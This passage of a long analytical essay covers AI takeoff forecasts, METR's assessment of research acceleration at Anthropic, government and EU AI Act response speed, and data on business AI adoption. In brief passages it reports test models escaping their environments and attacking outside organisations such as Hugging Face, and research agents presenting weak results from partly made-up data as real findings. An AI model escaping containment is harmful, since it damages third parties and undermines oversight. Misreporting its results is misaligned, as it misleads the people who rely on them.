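| Speed of researchers | 1.7 | About 5.8 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Speed of AI progress overall | 1.15 | 1.7 |

The table applies Cotra's reasoning to AI 2027's even split between algorithms and computing power. Cotra herself estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to be about four to nine times as fast at first. The required speedup then grows, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. For late 2026 she suggests a literal speedup of about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside.

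Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, close to her figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was so small and partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

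Anyone who finds it hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers work six or ten times as fast has reason to think that METR's estimate is too high, or that something besides AI explains more of it. But if the estimate is right, the strictest version of the argument about computing power is wrong. With ρ at −1, even unlimited researchers could only double the speed of research, which is less than the 2.4-fold speedup required in the table.

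The AI Futures team largely accepted METR's estimate. In August Kokotajlo, whose predicted dates were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. By 10 November he and all his co-authors expected one in 2027, and perhaps TED-AI too, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's assessment influenced them more than anything else, so a serious error in it would also undermine much of the new forecast.

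### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said this was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

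The missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of what might slow progress. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important claim for anyone worried about a takeoff, but outsiders cannot check the analysis behind it.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to its rivals. The hidden evidence also may not be conclusive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

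The finding had consequences for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated AI research is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)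 agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

In early November, as it prepared to sell shares, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public position had moved from "not yet" to "imminently" in about three months, although its private estimate was already close to the threshold in August.

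### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, and benchmarks mostly consist of questions whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research is less clearly specified and harder to check. OpenAI's figures on its own staff's work are useful because they come from real projects.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as the amount of code written or the number of experiments run.

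In November the company published more detailed measurements in a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

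Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict the forecasts. He compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time with measurements from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurements and 41 times as long as Google's. The task lengths on AI 2027's curve were more than 110 times as long as either company's. For the most advanced models in September, extrapolating from benchmarks gave almost 27 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes.

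A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but the 80% requirement probably exaggerates it. If a quarter of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible or badly explained, no agent can succeed 80% of the time. Naam's comparison also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI and may be ahead of it.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar pattern with different numbers. Redwood, an AI safety research group, estimated the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. For software tasks with results that are easy to verify, AI can handle tasks about 20 times as long as METR's. For randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the tasks it can handle are between a third and a half as long as METR's. If Redwood is right, benchmarks still overstate AI's abilities, but by far less than Naam suggests.

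The CRUX project tests AI agents on long, realistic jobs. In its first experiment, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test, which covered research that nobody can check automatically. The team found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of AI use, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

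The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections.

| Reviewers' scores | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The two agents began well, with ideas much like the original authors'. They then tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their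 AI budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this risk of bias because ordinary peer review is so erratic. Two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The experiment also had no human comparison, and a person with only six days might have failed too, since the original research took months. But lack of time doesn't explain the unspent budget or the failure to rethink a bad plan.

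The main runs used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model or the software around it.

CRUX and METR measured different things, and both could be right. At Anthropic, people can choose the questions, notice when an idea has failed and leave the engineering to AI. That could make progress much faster even if an agent working alone would produce a bad paper. A SAR, however, has to choose the questions and notice failed ideas itself. If judgement improves more slowly than engineering, Anthropic could sustain or exceed its doubled pace and still need its human researchers well after 2027.

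METR's evidence of faster progress comes largely from benchmarks. A company can double its rate of improvement on checkable tasks without doubling it on the judgement that the CRUX agents lacked. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has doubled both rates, though the redacted evidence might.

Researchers are trying to test this more directly. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents a scientific paper, asks them to write a follow-up, and grades the result against criteria that scientists have checked. It has 15 open problems from 10 scientists in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models,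 including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. If agents using those models still can't tell a failed idea from a finding, a SAR in 2027 will look much less likely, even if benchmark scores rise quickly.

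## Why might governments respond too slowly?

If automated researchers arrive in 2027, governments will have to respond with the laws, agencies and staff they have by then. The European Union, which started earlier than most, proposed its AI law in 2021 and won't apply all of it until 2028. Such delays have several possible causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A parliament may be slow to vote, or it may be able to vote quickly but hold back for fear of helping China.

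### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, argues that even a well-run government would struggle, because human deliberation doesn't speed up when technology does. It describes a scenario in which all the discoveries and inventions of the century from 1925 arrive within ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

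If events unfolded ten times faster, governments could fall behind because human thinking would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help with decisions, but people would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

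The missile crisis may exaggerate the difficulty of any single decision, since leaders can drop their other work in an emergency. The number of decisions is harder to deal with, because leaders can hardly do that for every crisis. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade, there is more than one nuclear close call a year, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and 30 newly independent states form within a year.

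The tenfold acceleration is a forecast. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect research to accelerate sharply once AI labour rivals the human total, though less in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The acceleration may be smaller than forecast if physical tests hold technology back. But the argument that governments might respond too slowly still applies, in a weaker form, to any speed-up, and METR thinks that Anthropic's pace has already doubled.

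### The EU's AI Act in years of AI progress

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, will apply even later. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

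The table shows how much AI progress would happen during each of these delays, measured in years of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025.

| Delay | Length, and years' worth of progress at the old rate | Years' worth at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to law in force | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Law in force to Commission powers over general-purpose models | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Proposal to those powers | 5.3 | 10.6 |
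| Postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Postponement for AI built into products | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Proposal to full effect | 7.3 | 14.6 |

The last column is for a future law that takes as long as this one did. The actual wait for the Commission's powers covered about six years' worth of progress, because the faster pace began only ten months before the wait ended. Even that figure assumes the whole industry moved at Anthropic's speed, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

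More AI progress during a delay doesn't necessarily mean more danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability-control gap" between what AI can do and people's ability to monitor and interrupt it. The paper notes that this gap can widen while safeguards remain adequate, and that a gap of constant size may already be unsafe. The table is a better guide to how outdated the drafters' picture of AI would be by the time anyone enforced their rules than to how much the danger would have grown.

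### Is legislative procedure to blame?

In *The closing window for AI governance*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations blames slow government responses on a mismatch between regulatory processes that take years and technologies that change within months. It adds that the EU's national and regional layers slow legislation further, and it expected the AI Act to be difficult to amend.

The Digital Omnibus is evidence against that last point. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley. That took eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act, even though the same Parliament and national governments had to agree to both.

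This comparison makes the procedure look faster than it is, because the Omnibus was a much smaller law that mainly gave people more time. Politicians usually find it easier to agree on a postponement than on a new duty. But they also added a new duty, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The EU can evidently bring a narrow AI rule into force within about a year when enough politicians want one.

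More than half of the seven years between the Act's proposal and its full effect came after it entered into force. Some of that time was meant to let companies prepare. The rest was due more to technical standards than to voting.

Slowness had one benefit for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, and the chapter on general-purpose models was added later, during negotiations with Parliament and the national governments. If the EU had passed the original text within a year, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it would have had a law sooner, but without the chapter that now matters most for a takeoff.

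### What officials can't see

A legislature can't respond to a model it doesn't know exists. In AI 2027, this is the main reason Congress does nothing for most of the year. Real legislators know somewhat more, because companies publish safety reports and admit to some incidents, but the companies still control most of the information. For example, legislators who read METR's assessment of Anthropic can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic withheld it.

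Even when officials have some information about an incident, they may still need to request more, as a European inquiry shows. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI rules on 2 August and sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules.

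On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

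The Commission therefore knew about the hacks for at least four months without opening a formal investigation. At the doubled rate of progress, AI advanced as much in those four months as it previously would have in eight. A lack of information can explain part of the delay, because the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Four months is also quick for a regulator using new powers for the first time against two of the world's richest AI companies.

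The more serious obstacle is legal. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that the hacks might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers dispute this, as Constantin (2026) had already reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the lawyers are right, the EU's enforcement powers are weakest over the stage of AI development where a takeoff would happen, and better information wouldn't fix that.

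### Too few technical staff

A government may have the legal power to act but nobody who can understand the information a company sends it. The Centre for Future Generations argues that governments need much deeper technical expertise throughout their institutions, although it doesn't estimate how many experts they lack.

The EU's missing standards fit this explanation only partly. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the Act, but without standards it has to work out for itself what the law requires. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development, and the Omnibus gives this delay as one reason for postponing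 the high-risk rules.

A lack of skilled civil servants can't fully explain the delay, because standards bodies rely heavily on experts from industry. Those experts also had to turn broad legal requirements into tests that a company could pass or fail, while researchers still disagree about how to test a model. More staff would help with that work, but they couldn't resolve the disagreement.

### Lobbying

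AI companies have an interest in weaker or later rules. The Centre for Future Generations writes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw their services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic, and that AI companies may do so more often. The threat becomes stronger as hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on these companies' products.

Lobbying does not seem to have decided the Omnibus's timetable, although Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that talk of "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the Omnibus. The missing standards would have given politicians a reason to postpone the rules even if no company had complained. The developers of the largest models probably have more money for lobbying than anyone else the Act covers, so if lobbying had decided the timetable, their deadline should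 have moved first. Instead, they came under the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026, as originally planned.

Raposo, a legal scholar, complains instead that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. She thinks the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time without fixing the problem. In her view, enforcing the original rules on schedule would have been a mistake. The length of the lag depends on which law was the right one, as it did with Ogburn's accident laws.

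### Fear of a rival, and fear at home

Governments may also hold back from slowing AI development because they expect a rival to benefit. If the United States slows its companies down and China doesn't, China catches up, and China has the same reason not to slow down alone. Neither could easily check whether the other was keeping a promise. The Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. It suspects that serious cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act.

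Companies outside the EU develop most of the leading AI models, so the EU has less to lose in a race than the United States. It passed a broad AI law first, while the American bills on the most advanced AI were still proposals in December 2026. This fits the theory that competition slows regulation, although Europe had regulated privacy earlier and more strictly than America before an AI race was a common concern.

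Rivalry between countries mainly delays rules that would restrain a government's own companies. But it gives governments a reason to hurry with security measures, export controls and defence contracts, which weaken a rival or protect the country from one. AI 2027 makes the same assumption about the American government in its scenario.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its AI 2040 scenario, expects fear at home to matter more. He thinks AI will seriously disrupt politics in both the United States and China well before superintelligence, making both governments cautious. In America, Republicans believe social media was censored for a decade and worry that AI companies will censor people too. Democrats worry about the power of technology entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. Chinese leaders care most about stability. AI could help them watch and censor the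 population, but it could also give people new ways to express discontent.

Ngo supports this with the example of the Cold War, when America could have competed much harder with the Soviet Union, but conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam took up much of its politics. America raced hardest in space, a fairly isolated field that didn't require the whole economy or culture to change.

That history also suggests how a race could continue despite domestic conflict. The American nuclear stockpile peaked in the late 1960s, in the middle of those conflicts. Building warheads, like going to the Moon, required little from most voters. AI research inside a few companies could be just as separate from most voters' lives, at least until many people lost their jobs because of it.

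Ngo's argument depends on how fast the takeoff is. He expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, over ten or twenty years, which would give voters and party officials plenty of time to become alarmed. In AI 2027, most of the change happens inside one company within months, and unemployment has hardly risen when the decisive vote takes place. Politicians could be as cautious as Ngo expects and still act too late. Ngo doesn't rule out a disastrous race, but he thinks treating one as inevitable makes it more likely.

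### Waiting for visible harm

Politicians often act only after something has gone wrong, as American states did with factory accidents. Waiting can be reasonable, because acting early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, but people may suffer while officials wait for better evidence. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses this problem, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma". Even for harms that already occur, such as AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

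Waiting for harm before regulating works tolerably well when early harms are small and resemble the later ones. It produces rules like the EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images, because the victims exist and can describe what happened to them. Waiting works badly if the first unmistakable harm is too large to reverse, as AI 2027 warns it could be.

Visible harm doesn't always bring quick action. The hacks of summer 2026 had four identifiable victims and led to two requests for information. People could see what had happened but disagreed about what it meant. One official might have seen an early case of AI escaping human control, and another a badly secured test.

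### When governments act within weeks

Governments can act very quickly in a crisis. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, and Congress approved a $700 billion rescue for the financial system 18 days later. In 2020, Britain's parliament passed its main coronavirus law within six days. The United States enacted about $2 trillion of economic relief 16 days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. These cases are evidence against the claim that legislatures cannot move at the speed of a takeoff.

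During the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, share prices and death counts gave everyone a fresh measure of the damage each day. In 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the first bank rescue, but the stock market fell sharply the same day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. Legislators have no comparable daily measure of the harm caused by their inaction on AI.

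The measures also mostly gave people money. Banks, airlines and households wanted the help, and central banks and tax authorities already had ways of delivering it. A rule against training a dangerous model would impose costs on powerful companies to protect people who might never know what harm it had prevented.

Financial reform after the 2008 crisis is a closer comparison with AI law, since it restrained companies that wanted to carry on as before. Congress approved a bank rescue 18 days after Lehman failed, but took 22 months to pass its main reform, the Dodd–Frank Act, in July 2010. Regulators then needed years to write many of the detailed rules. If AI were progressing at twice its old rate, 22 months would bring as much progress as more than three and a half years did before.

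The Covid response also shows why governments may struggle to act quickly on several emergencies at once. Lockdowns, relief payments and vaccine research displaced most other government business, which was possible because there was only one emergency at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several emergencies to overlap.

### The weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026, officials responded to a danger from AI before it had done any visible harm. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the US government.

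Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's most sensitive networks, had urged the operators of those networks to switch faster to "post-quantum" encryption, which relies on different mathematics that experts expect even quantum computers to be unable to break. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, responded the same day by calling for urgent action. Both agencies acted without needing a legislative vote and without waiting for criminals to steal anything.

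We can't tell exactly how quickly the governments responded, because the companies made their discoveries "in recent months" but are keeping the dates secret. The agencies may have had several weeks to prepare or much longer. They also issued mostly advice. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that operators of national security systems already faced a deadline on 1 January. In Britain, the target for the most important work is still 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. If AI progresses at twice the old rate, it will make more than eight years' worth of progress by then. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, though replacing two companies' encryption is a much smaller job than replacing a country's.

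The episode still counts against some of the usual explanations for delay. Officials learned about unreleased models because the companies chose to tell them. The NSA and NCSC employ people who understand encryption and could check the mathematics behind a weakness. Rivalry encouraged speed, since the companies warned that foreign laboratories might make the same discoveries. The companies also wanted the switch, so nobody had a strong reason to lobby against it.

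Most importantly, the agencies already had a remedy. The US standards agency, NIST, began its search for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024, so a response that took days or weeks relied on eight years of slow work. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to start work on standards for general-purpose AI models.

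## How fast are companies, markets and professions adapting?

A company can start using AI without waiting for a parliament or a standards body, and many have. Reorganising its work around AI takes longer, and most of the gains from earlier technologies came from that kind of reorganisation. In 2026, AI spread through American firms fairly quickly, but most used it for a small part of their work and had seen almost no effect on jobs or productivity.

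### Why electric factories took forty years

In 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David used this example in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) applies it to AI. David argued that factories were slow to electrify mainly because the old ones still worked, so replacing them was rarely profitable.

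In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Many later used "group drive", where each motor turned a section of shafting for several machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order the work required. Materials moved through faster, and a department could change its equipment without stopping the whole plant (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Architects and engineers had to work out the details for each kind of factory.

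Cheap electricity also depended on institutions. Prices fell sharply after about 1914, partly because political changes freed power companies from town governments and let them build regional networks. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, which was 45 years after the first electric motors in factories, according to Devine (1983). For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Over the next ten years, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

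Changes in the labor market also contributed. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. David and Wright think that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. The forty-year delay depended on the lifetime of buildings, the price of power and the supply of workers, so there is no reason to expect AI to take the same time. A law firm has no shafts to remove, but it may charge by the hour, train junior lawyers on routine work and require a partner to approve every opinion. It would have to change all three to get the full benefit of AI.

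Such changes can make productivity look worse at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 employees from making products to redesigning how it works. National accounts mostly don't count the redesign as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Later, the new system raises output, and because the investment behind it was never recorded, the statistics exaggerate productivity growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that, after counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged that AI was having a similar effect, which was small but growing.

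The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of flat productivity, but it can also be used to excuse a useless product, since a firm that bought one would have flat productivity too.

### How many firms and workers use AI?

Survey estimates of the share of firms using AI in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). The low figure came from the Census Bureau, which counts every firm equally, and the high one came from a survey that weights firms by how many people they employ. Weighting explains only part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that weighting the Census Bureau's own data by employment raised the share from 18% to 32%.

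Other headline figures cover unusual groups of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to report that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. But Benaich explains in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that the data cover firms that use Ramp. He also discusses a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

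The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to AI use across American firms, though changes to its questions make trends hard to follow. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 17%. The table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows it rising to 24.6% by early October 2026. Willison (2026) discovered, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, that the Bureau then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

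A chart from September 2025 seemed to show large companies using AI less, which led Willison to go back to the data. A year later, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February. The apparent decline had been a few weeks of noise. Firms predicted the trend better. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, which turned out to be only slightly too low.

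AI adoption varies more by industry than by company size. Around the start of 2026, 50–60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services were using AI. Restaurants and hotels were the slowest adopters in Ramp's data. Adoption also varies within health care, where Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

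More workers use AI than the figures for firms suggest, partly because some use it without a company-wide decision to adopt it. In a national survey in May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults said they used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). FRED Blog, using the same survey, puts weekly use lower, at 39.2% that spring, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. A Gallup study puts weekly use at 28% (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

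People still used generative AI for only 6.3% of all working hours in May, according to Nordqvist, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. Among firms that had adopted AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Individual workers most often used it for writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Many of these firms have added AI without reorganising their work around it, much like factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts.

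### Productivity, jobs and investment

Workers estimate that generative AI saves them time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. If they used all of that time to produce more, output per hour would rise by roughly the same percentage. But few executives report such a gain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

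Workers may overestimate the time they save, or they may use it to do their jobs better or finish earlier. A quicker first draft also doesn't help much if it waits a week for approval. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%, which is still less than 1% a year. They had mostly not yet used the models that appeared later in 2026. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

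The Census Bureau has asked firms twice how AI affected their total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% said AI had reduced it and 2.8% said AI had increased it. Two years later, the shares were 2.0% and 2.3% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). But Bonney and colleagues found that firms that had built AI into their operations and invested in it were more likely to have lost jobs. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if AI affects employment when firms reorganise.

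Young workers may already be worse off because of AI. A study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which Karger and colleagues review, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something other than AI could be responsible.

Companies attributed 208,000 American layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on the companies' own explanations, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting weak sales. Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres employs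 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) describes hiring as stalled.

Investment has moved much faster than any of this. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. They plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users across all the company's products, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT alone a year earlier.

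| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion in 2025 | Up to $740 billion planned for 2026 | Up about 80% |
| OpenAI's weekly users | Over 800 million, October 2025 | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | Up about 50% |
| US firms using AI | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | Up 42% |
| US workers using generative AI in their jobs | 40.7%, November 2025 | 45.2%, May 2026 | Up 11% in six months |
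| US firms saying AI cut their employment | 2.6%, winter 2023–24 | 2.0%, winter 2025–26 | Slightly down |

The number of firms using AI grew almost as fast in percentage terms as OpenAI's user base, but firms are slower to change what they do and whom they employ. Data centres are quicker to build because a few rich companies can decide to build them, and nobody else has to change how they work.

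### What economists expect

Most economists expect this slow adjustment to continue. In the survey that Karger and colleagues published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March 2026, the median person in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year to 2030, somewhat above the usual official and private medium-run forecasts of 2.0%. The table shows how much higher each group's forecast was under rapid AI progress.

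| Group | Overall forecast, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

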